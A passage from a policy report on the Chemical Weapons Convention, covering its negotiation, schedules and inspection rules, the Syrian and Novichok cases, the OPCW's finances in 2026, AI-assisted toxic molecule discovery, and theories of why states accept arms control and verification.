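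Kenyon links the American decision to the Gulf War, which had ended that February. Iraq's army had recently used gas but did not use it against coalition troops. The United States had won quickly without using gas, and it had other ways to threaten Iraq. Its officials seem to have taken much the same view of gas that Nixon's advisers had taken of germs in 1969, rather than concluding that they needed a stockpile to deter the next such enemy. If so, inspection was only part of the reason for agreement, because gas had also become less valuable to the country giving it up.

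### The chemical industry

Governments could dispose of their own stockpiles, but they also had to stop anyone from building new ones in ordinary factories. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, one problem that held up the talks in the 1980s was how to distinguish chemicals relevant to weapons from those in legitimate use. Most of the factories belonged to private companies, which worried that inspectors would learn their trade secrets.

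Those companies already faced export controls, which Western suppliers had been coordinating since 1985 in the Australia Group. The pressure for controls increased in 1989 after a scandal over a chemical plant at Rabta in Libya, which the West German firm Imhausen had helped to build. Vrije Universiteit Brussel and GRIP's *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1991) recounts how the affair showed how far the weapons were spreading. A British minister told Parliament that Britain and other producing countries had imposed controls on chemical exports until there was a comprehensive ban with verification (Hansard, 1989). Companies could therefore hope that a treaty would make their trade easier.

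Australia used this argument when it brought some 70 governments and the chemical industry together in Canberra in September 1989. Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, warned that without a treaty "honest traders" were more likely to face suspicion and discrimination (Hawke 1989, *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons*). He also pointed to trial inspections his government had carried out with Australian chemical companies.

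At the end of the conference, representatives of 95 per cent of the world's chemical production pledged their support. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, producers had previously been divided over inspections, and those from developing countries were the last to agree because they feared that a ban would hold back economic development. Kenyon writes that the industry's leaders had decided early on that they needed to be seen supporting the treaty for public relations.

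Unlike DuPont with its CFC substitutes, these companies had no new product to sell. They also had very little to lose, since hardly any of their income came from chemicals the treaty would ban. Inspections were the main burden on them, so negotiators worked to reduce that burden. Most plants report their output only in broad ranges. The inspecting organisation must classify the information it receives and control which staff can see it. It can also agree in advance with a government on how inspectors will work at a particular plant.

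The American drug industry, by contrast, opposed routine visits under the biological weapons protocol in 2001. The technology may explain part of the difference. A chemical inspector can test a sample for listed chemicals and learn little about anything else in it, so chemical companies had little reason to share the drug companies' fear that a swab would reveal trade secrets.

### One text from the chair

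In early 1992 the working text was still full of rival versions in brackets. On 19 March the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete draft to show that a finished treaty was within reach. The German chairman of the talks, Adolf von Wagner, then wrote his own draft, which recorded what delegates had agreed and supplied compromises where they had not agreed, as the chairs had done at the law of the sea conference.

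The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) shows that delegations still disagreed widely about challenge inspections. Some wanted to give the inspected state a few hours to prepare, others 72 or 144 hours, and somebody had suggested six months. One proposal would have let a state limit inspectors, in exceptional cases, to flying over the site. Some delegations wanted every request to go ahead automatically, while others wanted two-thirds of the treaty's executive body to approve it first.

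Russia had warned in February that it could not promise to destroy its stocks within ten years. Von Wagner kept the deadline but allowed a slower start and, if the parties agreed, an extension. China secured a rule that a state must destroy weapons it had abandoned in another country, because Japan had left large quantities in China in 1945.

Export controls were the last major dispute. Many developing countries thought the Australia Group was protecting its members' markets under the pretext of preventing proliferation. The treaty bars parties from keeping trade restrictions that are incompatible with their obligations, but parties can still argue about which restrictions are incompatible. To secure agreement, Australia promised on the group's behalf that members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the treaty.

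The conference sent the text to the United Nations on 3 September 1992, and 130 states signed it in Paris in January 1993.

### What the treaty bans and what it lists

The convention, like the biological treaty, uses a general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a party holds it for a permitted purpose. It also bans use, which the biological treaty does not, and it allows no reservations.

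The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its inspectors cannot check every chemical, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules only direct verification and do not define chemical weapons. A new poison that is on no list is therefore still illegal as a weapon.

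| Group | Example | Declare above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Nearly any production | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, for printing inks or mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

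Some Schedule 2 chemicals have lower thresholds, down to 1 kilogram. In the last group, the declaration threshold falls to 30 tonnes for plants making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because the same equipment might produce nerve agents or mustard gas. A state may hold no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medicine or testing gas masks.

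Governments can change the schedules without ratifying an amendment. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. This is faster than the usual procedure, but a single objection sends the proposal to a vote of all the parties.

### Phosgene in a plastics factory

Phosgene damages the lungs, and armies used it widely in the First World War. Manufacturers now use it to make polycarbonate plastics and polyurethane foam, so a ban on the chemical itself would close a large legitimate industry. Phosgene is the first entry in Schedule 3.

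Suppose a company makes 5,000 tonnes of phosgene a year at one site. Its government must send the OPCW a forecast at least 60 days before each year begins and a report on past production within 90 days after the year ends, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. The declaration gives the site's location, what the phosgene is for, and a range for the quantity, here 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a competitor who saw it would learn very little.

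The threshold applies to the whole site, so a company can't avoid it by dividing production among several buildings. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) gives an example of three plants on one site making 10, 5 and 6 tonnes. The total of 21 tonnes is below the threshold, so the company declares nothing. A factory that buys phosgene and turns it into plastic doesn't have to declare it either, because the Schedule 3 rules cover only producers.

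The 5,000-tonne site is well over the inspection threshold, so the OPCW may select it at random, with some weight for risk and geography. The government gets at least 120 hours' notice. Inspectors then have up to 24 hours to check that the plant matches its declaration and is not making any Schedule 1 chemical. They can examine pipes, storage areas, waste treatment and the outside of the reaction vessels, but they see the company's records only if the government agrees. Inspections of Schedule 2 sites can last up to 96 hours, with as little as 48 hours' notice.

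Such visits can be rare. The annual number of inspections at a country's Schedule 3 and "other organic" sites combined cannot exceed three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 200 such sites could receive up to 13 inspections a year, or one per site about every 15 years on average. With 1,000 sites, the limit of 20 would make the average interval 50 years.

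A government that made 20 tonnes of phosgene to fill shells would break the treaty without reaching any Schedule 3 threshold. Routine inspection would probably miss it, so negotiators also wanted challenge inspections.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

Graham Cooper, an adviser to the British delegation, recalled that negotiators first saw these inspections as "rather dramatic measures of last resort" (Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*). A party starts one by sending a request to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. The party must explain its suspicion and give the information behind it, but can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive.

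The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, it may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and only by a three-quarters vote of all its members. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain. Under the biological treaty, a single permanent member of the Security Council can block an investigation.

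The other deadlines come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Hours are counted from when the inspection team arrives at the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| Hour 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
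| Hour 24 | The state accepts the proposed boundary or offers another that includes all of it |
| Hour 36 | The team reaches the boundary, where it can watch exits and take air and soil samples |
| Hour 108 | The team gets access inside |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

Once inside, the team negotiates with the state over what it may see, a process called managed access. The state can cover equipment, switch off computers and remove sensitive papers. It can limit sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals or their traces. It can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If one of a site's 20 buildings is used for weapons and inspectors choose five, they have a 25 per cent chance of entering it. If four buildings are used for weapons, the chance of entering at least one rises to about 72 per cent.

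A state that refuses full access must make "every reasonable effort" to show that what it is hiding does not concern chemical weapons. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let one inspector look in from a doorway. Kenyon expected political pressure to stop states from hiding too much. That pressure could plausibly work on a government that cares about its reputation, but a government that is violating the treaty might prefer an inconclusive report to a damaging one.

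A guilty state would also have time to clean up, because it could have 120 hours, including the notice period, before inspectors came inside. From hour 36 inspectors can ask to examine departing trucks, but they have no right to search people or private cars as they leave, so a few vials or documents could easily be smuggled out. Removing tonnes of nerve agent and every trace of it from the pipes would be much harder, so the procedure is better suited to finding a military stockpile than a small laboratory.

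The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. After the final report, the Council considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. Some negotiators had wanted automatic sanctions, but many governments would not commit to them before knowing the circumstances. The parties can suspend an offender's rights under the treaty, recommend joint measures, or refer a grave case to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

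### Trade with outsiders

The treaty limits trade with non-parties, as the Montreal Protocol does. Parties cannot supply Schedule 1 chemicals to non-parties. From April 2000, three years after the treaty entered into force, parties could not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties or buy them from non-parties, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. Trade in Schedule 3 chemicals with non-parties can continue if the buyer's government certifies what the chemicals are for and that nobody will pass them on.

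This penalty is weaker than the ozone ban because the chemicals with the largest markets are in Schedule 3 or on no list, so a country outside the treaty can still buy most of what its industry needs. But the restrictions mattered to the United States, which in early 1997 exported chemicals on a large scale and had not yet ratified the treaty.

### The Senate vote

The treaty was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary's ratification on 31 October 1996 was the 65th, which set the date as 29 April 1997. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the treaty did not need the largest holders of the banned product to join first, so it would take effect even without the United States and Russia. If the Senate did not act in time, the United States would begin as a non-party, with no seat on the Executive Council and no Americans among the inspectors.

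Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. Opponents argued that Libya, Iraq, North Korea and other worrying states would stay out or cheat, and that inspectors could not find small-scale production. They said the inspections would expose business secrets and might violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. They also feared that the articles on assistance and trade would oblige the United States to share chemical technology and defensive equipment with countries such as Iran. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* had argued more broadly that such bans do not work, citing Italy, which joined the Geneva Protocol in 1928 and gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s. That example is weaker evidence about a treaty with inspectors, since the protocol had none.

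Supporters replied that a 1985 law already required the United States to destroy most of its chemical weapons, and that the treaty would make other countries do the same. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the American industry, supported ratification and warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports. That was only about 1 per cent of the industry's foreign sales, but the association's position made it harder for opponents to present the treaty as a burden on business.

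The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. It attached 28 conditions, one of which forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Before approving the treaty, senators removed five other conditions, including one that would have delayed American ratification until Russia ratified. The United States formally joined the next day, four days before the treaty took effect with 87 parties. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, ratified that November.

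## Chemical weapons since 1997: destruction, inspection and violations

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with 87 parties, and OPCW's *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons* now lists 193. Of the four United Nations members that have not joined, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified. Egypt has long linked its position to Israel's nuclear weapons. South Korea estimates that North Korea holds 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, but inspectors cannot verify this. The treaty's limits on trade with non-parties have not been enough to get these countries to join.

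### The declared stockpiles

According to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia and the United States held more than 90 per cent of the total. The eight countries have now destroyed all of it. Workers in Kentucky disposed of the last item, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023.

Russia and the United States both finished destroying their stockpiles late. The treaty gave them until April 2007 and allowed an extension of five years at most. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States almost six years later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the delays to technical complications and environmental concerns. Many Americans who lived near the depots, for example, did not want the army to burn nerve agents there. In 2011 the parties voted, with only Iran opposed,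 to let both countries continue past the final deadline if they reported regularly on their progress. The other parties could be patient because inspectors were watching the work and knew how much was left, and without inspectors a long delay would have looked much more like cheating.

The total covers only what governments admitted to having. It also leaves out Japan's abandoned weapons in China, which the treaty handles separately.

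### Routine inspection of industry

The OPCW has about 500 staff. Its annual budget of €83 million is more than 60 times what the biological weapons treaty cost to run at the end of the 2010s. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, its inspectors visited industrial sites 241 times a year. Nearly 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so the average was about one visit per site every 20 years, though inspectors went far more often to plants with the most dangerous chemicals.

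No routine factory inspection is publicly known to have exposed a secret weapons programme. This may be because nobody has misused a declared factory, because inspections deter people from trying, or because governments that cheat do so elsewhere, as Syria's did.

### Syria joins under threat

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). Syria was in a civil war, and its president, Bashar al-Assad, had kept it out of the treaty, which had been in force for 16 years. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's ally, then agreed with Washington on a plan for Syria to join the treaty and give up its chemical weapons. Assad accepted within weeks of the threat. He did so under pressure from both countries and to avert the strikes, according to Euronews' *Global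 chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

The OPCW's Executive Council gave inspectors in Syria unusual powers. They could visit any site that a member state named as part of the weapons programme, unless the OPCW's head thought the visit unwarranted. The OPCW and the United Nations both wanted to lead the operation. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's head, argued that the OPCW should lead because Syria was now a member. Uzumcu (2024) recalls that he accepted the UN Secretary-General's proposal to run the operation jointly, and that more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into a fund for it.

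Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By June 2014 ships had carried the last of them out of the country, and a specially equipped American ship neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. The government had just used its chemical weapons, but it cooperated with inspectors, who helped remove most of a working arsenal during a war.

### Naming the attackers

The attacks continued in 2014 and 2015, when government forces dropped chlorine on several towns. Chlorine has many industrial uses and is not on any of the treaty's lists, so Syria could legally keep it, but using it as a weapon breaches the treaty. Flatoff also records a government sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and the use of chlorine in Douma in April 2018. The United States launched air strikes after each, and the first strikes evidently did not deter the second attack.

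At first the OPCW could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but had no authority to say who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and the armed group Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks. Russia rejected the findings against Syria as unprofessional and vetoed proposals to extend the team's mandate, which ended in November 2017.

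Supporters of the team turned to the conference of all the treaty's parties, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. A new OPCW team later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out several attacks, including the one in Douma. Syria and Russia said Assad's opponents had staged the Douma attack. The 2018 decision also lets the OPCW help other countries identify attackers on their territory if they ask. Delegations were still arguing about this wider role in November 2025, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) shows.

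Publicly blaming a government for using chemical weapons does not make it stop. In July 2020 the Executive Council told Syria what it had to do to comply, and Britain complained in *96th session of the executive council of the OPCW* that Syria had not done so. In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) says no member had received this penalty before. Only the Security Council could have imposed a heavier one, and Russia could block it there. Assad stayed in power for more than three years after the suspension without giving up what he had hidden.

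### What Assad had hidden

Since 2014 the OPCW had refused to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, because samples and documents did not match what the government said. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited inspectors to look again. By autumn 2025 they had made five trips and found evidence of a nerve agent at an undeclared site, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the executive council of the OPCW*. Assad had declared 26 sites, but in March 2026 the United Nations reported that more than 100 others might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

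The largest discovery came in May 2026. The Syrian Network for Human Rights says teams recovered more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing it. They also found hexamine, an additive that investigators had already cited as evidence linking sarin attacks to government forces. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Syria said it had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

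In June the Syrian government added a production plant, two storage sites, empty munitions and a nerve agent ingredient to its declaration. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had seen destroyed since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The Syrian state news agency reported the destruction of a first chemical missile in November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

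The work may never be complete. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration, partly because Israel had bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. Israel said it wanted to keep the weapons from radicals. The OPCW also had to evacuate its team in March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

Russia welcomed the new government's cooperation but told the Security Council that the case could have closed years earlier if the OPCW had acted in good faith. The discoveries are strong evidence against that view, since Assad was hiding weapons. They also show how little the inspectors could do while he ruled. The inspectors could tell that his figures were wrong, but they found the munitions only after he was replaced by a government that wanted them found.

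### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents late in the Cold War. Russia did not declare them when it joined the treaty, and says it never had a Novichok programme.

In March 2018 somebody put a Novichok agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal's home in Salisbury, England. It poisoned Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter, but both survived. That summer a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had made it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denied involvement, and its proposal for a joint investigation won only six votes in the OPCW's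 Executive Council.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok agent, and OPCW tests confirmed the finding. Russian officials said their own doctors had found no poison and that Germany would not share its evidence. Russia invited OPCW experts to visit, but the two sides could not agree on the terms of the visit.

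Between these poisonings, in November 2019, the parties changed the treaty's lists for the first time, adding several families of nerve agents to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed some of the additions, and Russia proposed others. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack in Salisbury. Two months later somebody poisoned Navalny with an agent that closely resembled some of those on the list but was not on it. Using the agent was still illegal, but the new entries would not have required anyone to declare it.

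### Gas in Ukraine

The treaty lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their positions. Since November 2024 the OPCW has reported several times that samples from the Ukrainian front contained CS, a common tear gas. The OPCW did not say in those reports who had used it, because Ukraine had asked for technical help, not a finding of blame.

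Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. According to a headline in RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026), Russia has sent the OPCW about 40 diplomatic notes on the subject. The laboratory results leave little doubt that somebody used tear gas at the front, but they do not settle the American claim about chloropicrin.

### The inspection nobody has requested

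No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, although negotiators spent years on the rules.

One possible reason is that the threat of being caught deters governments from cheating. This may be true of some countries, but it is hard to confirm because a programme that was never started leaves no evidence. The threat was not enough to make Assad give up his hidden weapons, even though inspectors in Syria had special powers in addition to their ordinary ones.

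The procedure itself does little to block inspections, because stopping a request takes 31 of the Executive Council's 41 votes. In November 2026 Russia's ambassador complained that a politically united bloc held more than a third of the seats (Telyashev, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). If so, at most 27 members are outside the bloc, too few for Russia to stop an inspection that the bloc wanted.

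The political risk of making a request is a better explanation. A request publicly accuses another government, which can then request an inspection of its accuser. That would be a particular problem for the United States, because a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not allow. Governments also have less confrontational options. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance on its own soil, which needed nobody else's consent.

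Governments also have reason to fear that inspectors would find nothing. An assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which a laboratory could easily remove in the days before inspectors got inside. Russia could then have cited the clean report as proof of innocence. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew where to look. In the Russian cases, this seems the strongest reason not to request an inspection, because even a government that was certain of its accusation could expect an inspection to weaken its case.

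If a state refused to admit inspectors, the OPCW could not force entry. Suspension or a referral to the Security Council is not much of a threat to a country that has a veto or whose ally has one.

### The OPCW in late 2026

Other countries can still exclude Russia from the organisation's leadership. On 24 November 2026 Russia lost to Poland and Estonia with 46 votes, failing for the fourth year running to win a seat on the Executive Council (UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026)). This is embarrassing for Russia, but it also leaves the country that inherited the largest stockpile without a vote in the body that oversees inspections.

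The more immediate problem is money. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told the conference that week that a quarter of the year's budget was missing. Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that most of the shortfall is unpaid American dues and that work in Syria might have to pause. RIA Novosti puts the unpaid sum at about €20 million and says Dallafior ordered a halt to operational activity from 1 December while the organisation reviewed its plans for 2027. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reports that she also warned that operations could stop on 1 January.

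In September the United States told the Security Council that a separate fund covered the expected costs of the Syrian missions through 2027. But those missions also need the inspectors and laboratories that the main budget supports. In October, Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Washington had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons just as Syria was making progress.

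### AI and chemistry

AI that helps chemists find drugs can also suggest poisons. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had set their drug-discovery model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be more toxic. The scientists made none of them, and producing a nerve agent safely is a separate and difficult task. But inspectors who test samples only for listed chemicals could miss a weapon made from one of the new compounds.

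The OPCW has responded to AI mainly with research and expert meetings. It has an Artificial Intelligence Research Challenge, and in 2026 it brought 21 experts together in Seoul to discuss how AI is changing chemical research and industry. Neither places obligations on governments or on the companies that build AI models. News from the November conference was mostly about the budget and Russia's defeat in the Council election.

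## What the cases share and which explanations survive

The table compares the four regimes on the six questions set out at the start. Two failures have their own columns: the original seabed mining rules and the 2001 protocol that would have added inspections to the biological weapons treaty. Except in the last row, the answers describe what governments knew and faced when they decided.

| | Ozone, 1987 | Sea zones and passage, 1982 | Seabed mining, 1982 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Biological protocol, 2001 | Chemical weapons, 1993 |
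|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the harm established? | Partly: strong theory, little measured loss | Yes: overfishing, clashing claims | No: nobody had mined | Yes, though armies had little experience of it | Yes: Soviet and Iraqi programmes known | Yes: recent gas attacks |
| What did restraint cost? | Little for sprays, more elsewhere; substitutes on the way | Less than each side gained | A great deal for would-be miners | Little, in American eyes | Company and defence secrets | Large stocks, but of falling value |
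| Who held the technology? | A few companies | Navies and coastal states | A few companies and governments | Few armies, many laboratories | Many laboratories and companies | Two large arsenals, thousands of plants |
| Could parties check? | Mostly, from trade figures | Yes, ships are visible | Probably | No | In part | Yes for large stocks, less for small ones |
| What happened to outsiders? | Lost trade | Kept most benefits | Could mine under their own laws | Lost little | Would have lost little | Lost some trade |
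| Who led? | United States | Superpowers and coastal states | Developing countries | Britain, then the United States | Nobody willing to go on without Washington | United States, then a Soviet reversal |
| Result | Universal, and much stronger since | Widely followed, even by the United States | Rewritten before use | Nearly universal, secretly broken | Abandoned | Declared stocks destroyed, some cheating |

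The row on cost comes closest to separating the successes from the failures, but only if cost includes what a state gives away by letting inspectors in.

### Six common explanations

Scientific consensus helps to explain why governments tightened the ozone protocol so quickly, since firm evidence arrived soon after they signed it, but it explains the original signing less well. The biological protocol is the clearest case against consensus as an explanation, because by 2001 nobody doubted that germ weapons were dangerous, yet the talks failed. Governments also seem to weigh scientific warnings by what it would cost to act on them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in an excerpt in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, notes that Britain first called the ozone problem greatly exaggerated and later wanted strong controls on greenhouse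 gases.

The gas attack on Halabja fits the idea that treaties follow a visible disaster, but the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak does not, because it led to no inspections. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that even Cold War false alarms, in which technical failures raised fears of imminent nuclear attack, made governments much more open to arms control.

The explanation that states accept bans when they give up little has more support. Governments banned CFC sprays and germ weapons when they thought they were giving up little. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but states have kept them and mostly given up gas because nuclear weapons are worth more to them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, mocks the idea that hostile states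 will limit capabilities they consider critical. None of the six cases refutes this, but it is hard to see what could, since a sceptic can always say that a weapon a state gave up was never critical. The 2001 protocol is again evidence against a simple version of the explanation. Nearly every party had already renounced germ weapons, so the protocol required no further restraint, but it still failed, largely over the burden of being inspected.

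Support from leading firms could explain why negotiations on chemical weapons inspections succeeded and those on biological weapons inspections did not. Chemical companies endorsed a treaty in 1989, while American drug companies opposed routine visits in 2001. However, the French producer Atochem opposed the ozone treaty to the end, and the European Community joined anyway. Company support can also result from government pressure. DuPont changed sides partly because it expected regulation at home.

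Pressure from a leading state would explain the outcomes on ozone, where the United States pushed hardest for cuts, and on the biological weapons protocol, which failed after the United States rejected it. The law of the sea counts against this explanation, because most other states joined the convention without the United States.

Verifiability as an explanation fits the chemical treaty, which states would not sign until they had agreed on inspections. But they signed the biological treaty without any. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight of any kind. Governments evidently do not need verification to sign a treaty. Verification matters more after they have signed. Syria cheated on the chemical treaty and the Soviet Union on the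 biological one, but the inspectors in Syria at least knew that its figures were wrong.

### Why states refuse inspection

Arms races, like wars, waste money. Two rivals who end up evenly matched after years of spending could have agreed to stay evenly matched and kept the money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom make such agreements. Fear of cheating is part of the reason. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but they would also learn things that would help an enemy in a war, such as where the defences are weak. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

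In a simplified form of their model, which leaves out the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat if

*R* × [*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] ≥ *pG* − *m*

Here *p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is the gain from having the new weapon, and *m* is the cost of trying to build it. *R* is the reward for compliance, which the state loses when the other side finds out about the arming. It loses *R* even if the arming succeeds, because it will then reveal the weapon to bargain with it.

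Suppose that *p* is 0.2, *R* is 10 and *m* is 1. The detection needed then depends on how much the weapon is worth:

| Gain from the weapon (*G*) | Chance of detection needed (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 35 | 50% |
| 25 | 25% |
| 5 | None |

If any inspection that catches more than 40 per cent of attempts to cheat would expose too many secrets, the two sides cannot agree to ban the most valuable weapon. But they can ban the middle one with limited inspections and the least valuable one without inspections.

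Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after 1991, on arms talks between the world wars and on the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and at the agency that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Between the wars, governments limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to watch, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspection partly to hide that some of its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level".

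The theory also explains a good deal about the biological and chemical treaties, though neither was among their cases. American officials in 1969 put little value on germ weapons, which places these weapons near the bottom row of the table, so they could accept a ban without inspectors. They valued gas more highly and insisted on inspection. Managed access later raised the amount of inspection that states could safely allow, and the Gulf War seems to have lowered the value the United States put on gas. Either change could have made agreement possible, and because both came within a few years, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

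The theory fits less well in two respects. In the model, each side knows what the weapon is worth to the other, but the United States wrongly believed that Soviet leaders shared its low opinion of germ weapons. A state caught cheating also loses its reward in the model, whereas Syria's government kept its hidden weapons despite losing its vote in the inspecting organisation.

Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to ease when states can observe each other from a distance. In an example from outside arms control, scientists traced illegal CFC-11 to eastern China without entering a factory there. A trusted independent inspectorate can also help if neither side's spies get into it.

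### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales to find which make this problem worst. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used.

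| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits without inspectors at first | Warships: limits without inspectors |
| Uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel plants: limits with intrusive inspection | Spacecraft since about 1970: no new limits on weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". It contains five technologies, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider badly flawed.

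Vaynman and Volpe group chemical technology with nuclear fuel, which seems to explain why states accepted chemical inspectors but never agreed on biological ones. In their online appendix, however, they give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings: military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, the military role is narrow, and the civilian role is wide. The ratings alone therefore cannot explain why states agreed to inspections for one and not the other.

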